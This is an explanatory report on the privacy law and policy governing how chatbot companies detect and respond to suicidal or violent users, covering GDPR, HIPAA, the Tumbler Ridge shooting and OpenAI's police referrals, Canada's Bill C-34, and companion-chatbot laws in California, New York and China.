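Explicit consent is the most obvious exception for a chatbot company operating in Europe. The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", so a sentence deep in the terms of service isn't enough. The user should be able to refuse crisis review and still use the chatbot, and withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it. An opt-in feature such as Trusted Contact is closer to this standard than automatic scanning, although the company also needs a lawful basis for holding the contact's details.

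Another exception covers a person's "vital interests", which in practice means matters of life and death. For health data, it applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. The standard example is an unconscious patient. Someone typing coherently about suicide may well be capable of consenting, and a refusal doesn't make them incapable. The exception applies much more clearly to a user who stops replying during an attempt, and perhaps to someone in severe psychosis.

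Even then, the vital interests exception could cover only the last step, calling an ambulance. A company that scans every conversation to find the few people in danger also uses the data of millions who are not, and it can't claim that an emergency justified reading their messages before it knew of one. It would need another legal basis for the scanning.

The public interest exceptions are broader, but they apply only where EU or national law permits the particular use and protects people's rights. British law has such a provision for protecting children and adults at risk, which may allow a company to act without consent when asking for it would be unreasonable or would defeat the purpose. A government that wants chatbot companies to look for suicidal users could pass a similar provision that also specifies who may read the conversations and whom they may tell.

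There is also an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public". Facebook might have been able to use it for some public posts, but it would be very hard to apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

### Why HIPAA usually doesn't apply in the United States

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, applies only to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and the businesses that handle patient data for them. It doesn't protect everything Americans say about their health, although they often assume it does. The Stanford ethicist David Magnus told CBS News that Facebook, Amazon and Google are not covered entities under the law. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is usually not covered for the same reason.

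The same sentence can therefore have different protection depending on where someone types it. If a hospital gives patients a chatbot and hires an AI company to run it, the company must generally follow HIPAA for those conversations. If a patient writes "I told my doctor I was fine, but I'm not" in an ordinary ChatGPT account, HIPAA doesn't cover it.

Other laws fill part of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online therapy service, to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had shared users' health data with advertisers after promising to keep it private. Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects health information that HIPAA doesn't cover, including what a company infers about a person's health. These laws mostly limit what a company may do with sensitive data, while recent state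 laws on companion chatbots require some operators to have a plan for responding to suicidal users.

Even if HIPAA applied, it would allow some alerts. It lets a provider disclose information in good faith to prevent a serious and imminent threat, if the disclosure goes to somebody who can help and fits the provider's ethical standards. Celedonia and colleagues propose that social media companies take on duties like a doctor's, including acting competently, putting users' interests first and keeping their confidences except in cases of danger. Under this proposal, a company that reads conversations for signs of suicide could not use what it finds to sell advertising.

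### What a company may disclose and when it must act

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents. But a provider may disclose messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" to the user or anyone else requires disclosure without delay.

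The exception allows disclosure but doesn't require it, so a company that learns of a suicide plan and decides not to call anyone has not broken this law. Another statute does require online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of. For suicide and most threats of violence, Congress left the decision to the company, so OpenAI's referrals to the police depend largely on its own policy.

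The emergency exception also covers only disclosures to government. It would allow a company to give the relevant messages to a 911 centre, but the company would need the user's consent to send them to the user's sister. One legal advantage of having users name a contact in advance is that they can give this consent then. Leaving the transcript out of the alert, as OpenAI does with trusted contacts, also reduces the legal problem.

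How far the Act applies to chatbots is debatable. Congress had in mind services such as email, where a company carries messages between people, whereas a chatbot user writes to the company's own software. If the Act doesn't apply, users aren't protected by its ban on disclosure and would have to rely more on the company's privacy policy and state law.

Therapists, unlike these companies, can have a duty to act. The best-known source is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a patient told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to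 someone else must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Many states adopted some version of the rule, though some allow therapists to warn without requiring it.

This duty is hard to extend to a chatbot company. The court based it on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers. Courts can also judge a therapist's mistakes against professional standards, and the therapist has usually met the patient. A chatbot company may have only an account name and a conversation that could be fiction.

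*Tarasoff* also concerned violence against another person. In 1978, a California appeals court declined to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not warned a suicidal patient's parents, partly because confidentiality is important in treatment. Ten years later, the state's supreme court ruled that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. Like many chatbots, the pastors offered support without being licensed therapists. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering counsel.

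These rulings offer chatbot companies only limited protection. The Raines' claim of defective design, for example, doesn't depend on a therapist's duty to warn. A company may also take on a duty by its own actions. Under a long-standing principle of American law, someone who starts to help another person can be liable for doing it carelessly, if the carelessness increases the danger or the person relied on the help. A user who doesn't call 988 because the app said someone may contact their sister could make this argument.

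That gives companies a reason not to review conversations. A company that never reviews them can say it didn't know a user was in crisis, but paying people to read them creates a record of what they saw and when. A law could reduce this disadvantage by protecting companies that review conversations with reasonable care, but not those that ignore clear warnings.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Even a service that people contact for help can lose their trust over how it handles their data. In January 2022, Politico reported that the nonprofit Crisis Text Line had given Loris, a for-profit company it had founded, data from its conversations with users. Loris used what it learned to develop customer service software. Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris and hoped the company's success would help pay for the crisis line.

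Crisis Text Line said in its defence that it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms, which it linked to in an automatic reply at the start of the conversation. It also argued that spreading what counsellors had learned about empathy was a good use of the data. Critics doubted that someone texting for help in a crisis can meaningfully agree to a long legal document. Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

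Removing names reduced the risk to texters, and nobody showed that Loris had identified any of them. The main objection was to how the conversations were used. People had described their crises to get help, and many would not have expected those conversations to help a business handle complaints. A texter who disliked the terms could in theory have stopped texting, but that meant going without help, so accepting them was hardly a free choice.

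Chatbot companies have the same problem, but they hold more data and have a stronger commercial motive to use it, because conversations can help them improve their models. The safest course would be to keep crisis flags and reviewers' notes out of model training and advertising, and to say so in the sentence that asks for permission. If a company wants to use crisis conversations to improve its safeguards, it can ask separately some weeks later, when the user is more able to refuse.

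### What to ask before a crisis

The most useful information in an emergency is an address. Facebook had to piece together a location from what it knew about an account, and an IP address often shows little more than the city, or the wrong country if the user has a privacy tool switched on. American internet phone services use a simpler method: they ask customers to register an address for 911 calls. A chatbot company could also let users register an address, store it separately, and promise to look at it only in an emergency. Some users would refuse, and others would move and forget to update it.

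A company can also ask users whom to contact and whom not to contact. The second question would help someone whose husband is the danger. The company could ask permission for human review plainly, such as "If our software thinks your life may be in danger, may a trained person read that conversation?" It could ask separately about calling emergency services, since someone might welcome human review but fear a visit from the police. Asking all of this at sign-up would be rather grim, so the company could wait until the second week.

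The company has to infer from the conversation, rather than from any form, whether a person means what they have just written, whether they are alone, and whether they are still at the address they gave earlier. The hardest inference may concern consent. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder agrees to human review in March, when she is well, because she knows what her manic episodes are like. In October, having slept for two hours in three nights, she feels wonderful and withdraws her consent. The GDPR entitles her to do this, and the company must stop relying on that consent. It could keep reading under the vital interests exception only if her life were in danger and she were incapable of consenting, but the best evidence of either would be in the conversation she has just asked it not to read.

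## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and referral to the police

American law generally lets chatbot companies decide whether to report a dangerous user to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to report Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people and injured about 25 others before taking her own life. Five of the dead were pupils at the town's secondary school. Eleven days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company had known of her account since the previous summer.

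### What OpenAI did about the account

In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the user's account and that human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral at the time.

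The letter doesn't mention the disagreement among staff that The Wall Street Journal first reported. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw an imminent risk to others and recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that a single call to the RCMP, Canada's national police force, could have prevented the shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In response, OpenAI called the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and said it remained committed to working with governments and police. No court has tested the allegations. Survivors and victims' families have also sued, and *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs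 suing OpenAI* (Global News) reports 37 claims against the company and Sam Altman.

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. She seems to have used ChatGPT for months after the ban. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes a court filing in which OpenAI said she had complained about updates it made that autumn. A ban without a referral can therefore leave everyone worse informed, because the company loses track of the user and nobody else is monitoring them.

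Little of what she wrote is public. OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the conversations. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were some of them in September, without disclosing its sources. A federal judge has since refused to keep the chats entirely sealed, allowing only narrow redactions.

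On December 7, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it does not have the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers may help to defend the chatbot's replies, but they also seem like a warning sign that software could have detected, since few users can have prompted 1,800 refusals. If many of the refusals came after the ban, they also gave OpenAI chances to find the second account.

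### A looser rule for calling the police

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A referral no longer requires a user to discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT, because a user might not mention all three even when there is a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account today.

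Someone planning an attack has no particular reason to give a chatbot the date, so the old approach was likely to miss dangerous people who were vague about their plans. The new approach is harder to apply consistently, because reviewers who would easily agree on whether a user named a school may well disagree about a user who has written about shootings for a week without naming anyone.

O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the shooting. OpenAI seems, then, to have begun revising its criteria before the attack. O'Leary doesn't mention the company rechecking accounts it had banned under the old criteria. Rechecking them would have been much less work than scanning new conversations, and it might have led the police to Van Rootselaar.

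In April 2026, OpenAI described how it handles conversations flagged by its software. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on. In a limited number of cases, staff then investigate further and assess the risk using structured criteria. If the risk of harm to others looks imminent and credible, the company notifies the police. A banned user can appeal, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a police referral or learn that one has happened.

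The company also promised Canada direct contacts with its police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds that its software uses. The checks matter because human reviewers can only assess what the software sends them.

### What "over 200 referrals" leaves out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. By comparison, Facebook's suicide programme was sending about ten reports a day to emergency services in 2018. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so the number doesn't show whether the looser criteria led to more referrals. The company also didn't disclose which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to an arrest, or how often the police found that the user posed no danger.

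OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support. One described a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities alleged that for two months he had written to ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but it can't be one of the 200 that OpenAI made from July onward, because the man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, which puts his arrest around June 20.

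The man denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If this is accurate, the objection is serious, because the replies could show whether he was writing a story, answering a question or getting encouragement. OpenAI's other example was a cyberstalking case in Florida.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months after that. It said the report would include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it hasn't committed to any particular numbers. The most useful data would be the share of reviewed cases that OpenAI referred to the police and what the police found when they followed up.

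OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. These are separate from the 200 referrals, in which OpenAI contacted the authorities on its own initiative.

### Why OpenAI treats self-harm differently

In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons, and this still seems to be its practice for adults. In its April 2026 description, OpenAI mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. It says it gives users at risk of harming themselves crisis resources and alerts a contact if they have chosen one.

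OpenAI can still act otherwise. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* quotes OpenAI's policy on government data requests, which permits disclosure to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to "a person". That wording covers both the user and anyone the user might attack.

OpenAI's position on minors is different. In September 2025, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. The company's later overview of its safeguards is consistent with this, as it mentions "emergency responders" alongside parents, but the April post mentions only parents. OpenAI hasn't published how long it would keep trying to reach a parent, or whether it has ever called the police about a suicidal teenager.

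| | User may harm others | User may harm themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The account | OpenAI may ban it | The user normally keeps it |
| Whom OpenAI may tell | The police | A linked parent or a trusted contact; for minors, possibly emergency services |
| If an adult has set up nothing in advance | OpenAI can still call the police | The user gets supportive replies and a helpline |

Other companies mostly reserve the right to act in an emergency but do not describe a procedure for doing so. Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy allows it to disclose personal data when necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. Google's policy on government requests allows it to give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and the policy lists school shootings and suicide prevention as examples. Meta says it works with the police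 when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm, and its programme for suicidal Facebook users is years older than its chatbot. Users of Claude, Gemini or Meta AI cannot learn from these policies how likely the company is to contact the authorities.

The people in danger from an attack have not agreed to the risk. This is a better reason for OpenAI's distinction than privacy, which can't justify it alone because a violent fantasy is as private as a suicidal one. A classmate whom a user wants to shoot doesn't know about the conversation and can't protect herself. The police can also do more in such a case, such as warn a school or look for weapons. When a suicidal person is alone at home, armed officers at the door may add to the danger, and fear of such a visit can stop others from confiding in anyone.

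These arguments are weaker when a user has already begun a suicide attempt. In that case a crisis line would send help, without the person's consent if necessary. OpenAI's reviewers know less than a counsellor, so they have good reason to call emergency services much less often. But a user who reports an attempt in progress has removed most of the doubt, and a helpline number may be useless to them within minutes. OpenAI could make a narrow exception and request an ambulance when it knows where the person is, while keeping its rule for users who are only thinking about suicide.

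### When a user may harm both

Some users are a danger to both themselves and others. Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI published its August 2025 policy amid news coverage of a Connecticut man who had confided paranoid beliefs to ChatGPT and killed his mother and himself. In the database of American mass shootings that the criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley compiled, most perpetrators were suicidal beforehand or meant to die in the attack.

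Very few suicidal people attack anyone, so a company that treated every suicidal user as a possible attacker would send police to many people who are a danger only to themselves. But reviewers who handle self-harm should at least look for signs of a threat to others, and those who handle violence should look for signs that the user wants to die. OpenAI doesn't explain in its public description whether one person considers both risks.

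A father who has lost custody of his children might write that he can't live without them and that "none of us should have to go through this". The first statement calls for support, and the second may be a threat to the children. A reviewer who notices only the despair might rely on the chatbot to respond and not refer the case to the police. A reviewer who notices only the threat might refer it without mentioning that he is suicidal, which could make a police visit more dangerous for him and the officers. A referral in a case like this should describe both risks and quote enough of the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, for the police to judge the situation.

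Psychosis raises a similar problem. Someone who talks about attacking imagined persecutors can qualify for a police referral under OpenAI's rule even though they mainly need treatment. The experts who now help with difficult cases could be most useful here, by suggesting that the police bring a mental health team.

### Whether one account justifies a lower threshold

In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers had the shooter's conversations alongside an unknown number of others about violence, and most of the people who wrote those presumably never attacked anyone. The shooter's conversations are easier to read as a clear warning now that the shooting has happened. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thinks a reporting duty deserves consideration, but she told reporters she didn't want the case seen as "something so easy that was overlooked", according to 620 CKRM, a Canadian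 radio station.

Some OpenAI staff reportedly wanted to call the police at the time, so the criticism of the company isn't based only on hindsight. But being right about one user doesn't show that their judgement was reliable. Assessing that would require knowing how many other accounts they recommended referring that summer and what those users went on to do.

O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would refer the account today doesn't prove much either, because any rule would flag a known attacker if it were loose enough. The harm a rule does depends on how many other people it flags. OpenAI could measure this by having reviewers who don't know the outcomes apply the old and new criteria to all the accounts it banned for violence in mid-2025, then counting the extra referrals. Police forces could then help establish how many of those users had since hurt anyone.

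Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so the leaders who saw no imminent attack may have been correct in the ordinary sense of "imminent". If so, their mistake was to treat a ban as enough for anything short of an emergency. A worrying user who doesn't seem about to act needs a slower response than a 911 call, such as a referral to one of the threat assessment teams that some police forces and schools run. American law makes such referrals harder, because the exception that allows a company to disclose messages covers emergencies that require disclosure "without delay".

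It is also unclear whether a call would have stopped Van Rootselaar. The RCMP said after the shooting that officers had been to her home several times over mental health concerns and had once taken guns that their owner later got back. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded the police to reassess her, or they might have only added it to a file that already contained stronger reasons for concern. British Columbia's claim about a single phone call is plausible, but it depends on what the police would have done next.

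The case is a strong argument for finding banned users who return, rereading old files when the criteria change, and having somewhere to send cases that aren't urgent, but a much weaker one for calling the police about everyone whose conversations look like the shooter's.

### Canada's proposals on reporting

In response to the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, supported a national threshold above which AI companies would have to report people who plot or threaten violence. The province also asked the federal government to make such reports mandatory. The federal government's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on June 10, 2026, does not require them. In The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), Sharma, the province's attorney general, says the minister responsible, Marc Miller, told her he preferred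 guidelines. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that by September she was also seeking Criminal Code changes to hold AI to account.

Bill C-34 would instead require companies to disclose their practices. *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) quotes a clause that would make them publish the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide whether to notify the police, along with the number and circumstances of those notifications. A review after five years would consider whether to make reporting compulsory. These disclosures would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's figure of 200, though a company could apparently comply by stating that it has no criteria.

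Another clause requires the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal ideation or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone, and to direct them to a crisis service that is open at that moment and where they can reach a human being. Requiring the service to be open is sensible. But the clause covers any suicidal ideation, so it could interrupt many people who are in no immediate danger and had only begun to talk. A person who intends to attack others could also ignore the referral, and nobody else would be informed.

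Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes mandatory reporting. In March, he argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* (Geist, 2026) that a conversation with a chatbot is more like a search or an email than a public post. In his view, companies could find threats only by monitoring these private exchanges, and a legal duty to report would encourage them to report too much. This is a convincing objection to new monitoring, but OpenAI already scans conversations for violence. For a company that does, a duty would mainly change what happens after its staff read something alarming.

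Heavy penalties could lead companies to report too many conversations to the police, even without a duty to report. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary of the bill, puts the maximum fine at 5 percent of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. An opinion article in The Epoch Times predicts that companies will protect themselves by monitoring more conversations and reporting more of them to the police.

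Van Dort proposes requiring companies to report serious threats to a tipline, where experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. The proposal follows the American CyberTipline, to which companies must already report child sexual abuse material. Experts outside the company would have no commercial reason to stay silent and no lawsuit to fear. The volume of reports could be a problem, however. OpenAI alone sent the CyberTipline 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and software can recognise a known illegal image far more reliably than it can tell a threat from fiction. Van Dort also points to the European Union, where online platforms must promptly inform the authorities about suspected threats to life or safety. That duty concerns suspected crimes, so a user's plan for suicide would not ordinarily trigger it.

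By December 5, the parliamentary committee studying Bill C-34 had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide whether British Columbia gets the duty it asked for. If the bill passes unamended in 2027, the review of mandatory reporting would take place in about 2032.

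## What the laws of California, New York and China require

California, New York and China have laws on what a company must do when a chatbot user expresses suicidal intent, and Canada has a bill before parliament. All three laws regulate chatbots that act as companions, and it isn't always clear whether they cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025, and according to the law firm Nelson Mullins, it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a "companion chatbot" to users in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity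 or technical help, as well as some video game characters and smart speakers.

The word "only" matters because people use ChatGPT and Claude both for office work and for personal conversations, such as about a divorce. On a plain reading, the law covers both chatbots, and Anthropic has published the kind of protocol that the law requires. Narrower definitions would suit the companies better. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that tech companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

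Under SB 243, a company may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The company must also publish details of the protocol on its website. The wording about content is clumsy because a very cautious company might take it as a reason to stop its chatbot from asking people whether they are thinking about suicide, which is the first thing a Lifeline counsellor does.

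Some duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

From July 1, 2027, companies must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis, would instead have required them to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot brought up the subject. It would also have required regular independent audits. According to a later analysis, lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters over this and the new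 exemptions.

Comparing the number of detections with the number of referrals would have been useful, because a large difference would have shown that people were not being referred to a helpline. The number of times the chatbot brought up suicide would have been harder to interpret, since it would have included both dangerous suggestions and good questions. The final law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but, as the Daily Journal points out, gives no guidance on which methods qualify.

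Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law provides for no civil penalties.

### Adam's Law and the duty to tell a parent

In September 2026 Newsom signed a second law, named after Adam Raine. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 1, 2027 a company that allows children to use a companion chatbot must do at least one of two things if it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided that this doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline.

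A company can therefore comply without contacting a parent during the crisis. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, doesn't make this clear, because it describes the bill as "requiring notice to a parent" when there is a credible threat. The company must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

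An earlier version of the bill, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of harm. The final law has a higher threshold and no fixed deadline, but it protects children whose parents are dangerous, which the earlier version apparently did not. That seems a fair trade-off, though a company can now avoid the difficult judgement about a family by always choosing the helpline.

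Adam's Law also limits children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. These limits end the session, unlike the reminders in ChatGPT for Teens. The law makes no exception for a child who discloses suicidal thoughts just before a limit takes effect, so a company would have to reconcile the limit with its separate duty to provide "timely in-service support".

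Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, when most California laws signed this year take effect. Its own crisis protocol and time limits start six months later, so California may not require break reminders for children during those six months.

### New York and the other states

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Its central duty, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), is that a company providing an AI companion must have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm. When the company detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. New York expressly requires detection, while California's law only implies it. Companies still decide how to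 detect these expressions and what to do beyond the referral.

*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in full, defines an AI companion more narrowly than California does. The definition covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The act excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that this excludes ChatGPT, even for a user who confides in it every night.

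The company must tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. The notice doesn't suggest a break. The state's attorney general enforces the act, can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and can go to court before anyone has been hurt. The penalties go to a suicide prevention fund.

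By September 2026 twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, all requiring companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that from 2027 protocols in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon must also include escalation for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law is the most specific. If someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. Several states also require protocols to cover severe emotional crises, which could help some users with psychosis or mania who never mention suicide.

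### China's final rules and the draft

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that went further than any American law, and invited comments on them in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). Under Article 11 of the draft, if a user explicitly said they would kill or harm themselves, a human would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

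Five Chinese government bodies issued the final rules on April 10, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), and they took effect on July 15. The final rules no longer require a human to take over the conversation, according to a complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Under Article 13, when a user clearly shows an extreme state that threatens their life, such as suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene with measures such as providing assistance. It must still promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

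The final rules are stricter in some other ways. The draft required companies to collect an emergency contact at registration only from minors and older people, while under the final version companies must require emergency contact details from users generally. The final version also adds fines. But it drops a duty to report to the authorities when a user presented a major safety hazard. That duty could have put some people in crisis on a government list.

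Article 13 also requires the chatbot to respond to extreme mood swings with calming words and encouragement to seek help. This could cover a manic user who never mentions death, which is an advantage over SB 243. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), a paper in a Chinese university journal, argues that the rules use too narrow a criterion to define vulnerable groups and should take mental condition into account. It also finds some definitions unclear. The rules cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction and exclude question-answering and work assistants that don't, so a general-purpose chatbot could be covered or excluded depending on how someone uses it.

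| | California, SB 243 | New York | China, final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a suicidal user | Refer to a crisis service | Detect and refer | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Reminders | Breaks for known minors, every three hours | Notice that the chatbot isn't human, at the start and every three hours | Time spent, every two hours |
| What the company discloses | Protocol online; yearly referral count from July 2027 | No publication duty | Safety assessment sent to the regulator |
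| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured people | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Regulators, with fines up to 200,000 yuan or an order to stop the service |

The Chinese duty to contact someone resembles ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, but that feature is optional and OpenAI warns the user first. China's rules don't require companies to give users a choice or a warning. They require companies to protect privacy while identifying people at risk, but Article 13 has no exception for a guardian who beats the user. A user who fears a call to their guardian could register a false number or not tell the chatbot about their distress.

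### Inflection's protocol, clause by clause

The one-page *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) from Inflection AI, the American company that makes the chatbot Pi, is one example of how a company can comply with California's SB 243. It cites the law and is dated ten days before the law took effect.

In the opening clause, Inflection promises that when it detects content about suicide or self-harm, Pi will immediately acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek support and direct them to local crisis services. ThroughLine supplies the listings, as it does for Claude's banner. As written, this meets the duty to refer. But readers can't tell whether a separate classifier or Pi itself detects the content, how strong the signs must be, or how often the system misses someone.

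Three other clauses address the duty to prevent harmful content. Inflection runs its own safety tests, gives Pi many examples of good replies in a crisis, and regularly assesses the quality of Pi's responses. It publishes no scores or pass mark, so readers can't tell how often Pi fails the tests. It also doesn't say whether clinicians wrote the examples.

Pi will also interrupt conversations that could encourage suicide, and may temporarily pause a chat so that the user takes a break. SB 243 doesn't require a pause. Inflection says the pause would come in addition to crisis resources, so the person should at least have a number to call, but the company doesn't specify a maximum length. A five-minute pause might help someone put the phone down and find their flatmate, but one that lasted all night would cut off a person who had just asked for help.

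Inflection tells users in their first chat, and whenever they ask, that Pi is AI. This probably satisfies California's law, SB 243, which requires the notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. New York requires the notice to be repeated, which the protocol doesn't mention, though Inflection may handle that elsewhere. The company also states that Pi is suitable only for adults, which covers SB 243's duty to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Inflection doesn't explain what happens when a user says she is 15, which would trigger the California law's duties toward known minors.

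The remaining clauses concern improvement. Inflection analyses users' feedback to find "systemic issues", which can improve the next version of Pi but doesn't help someone who writes in tonight about a friend in danger. The company also promises to update the protocol with new evidence-based methods, but doesn't name the method it uses now. The protocol doesn't mention a person reading conversations, so users can't tell whether anyone at the company deals with crises at night, or at all.

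None of these omissions clearly violates SB 243, which requires companies to publish "details" and leaves them to decide which ones. Anthropic's protocol gives more detail on what triggers its banner, but it also omits error rates and staffing.

### Enforcement so far

No public case seems to rely on SB 243's right to sue or on New York's companion law. State officials have instead used older laws. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, alleging that the company preyed on children and led them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The claims rest on consumer protection and data privacy law, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Kentucky AG Moves To Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats* (2026). Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chats a few weeks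 before the suit.

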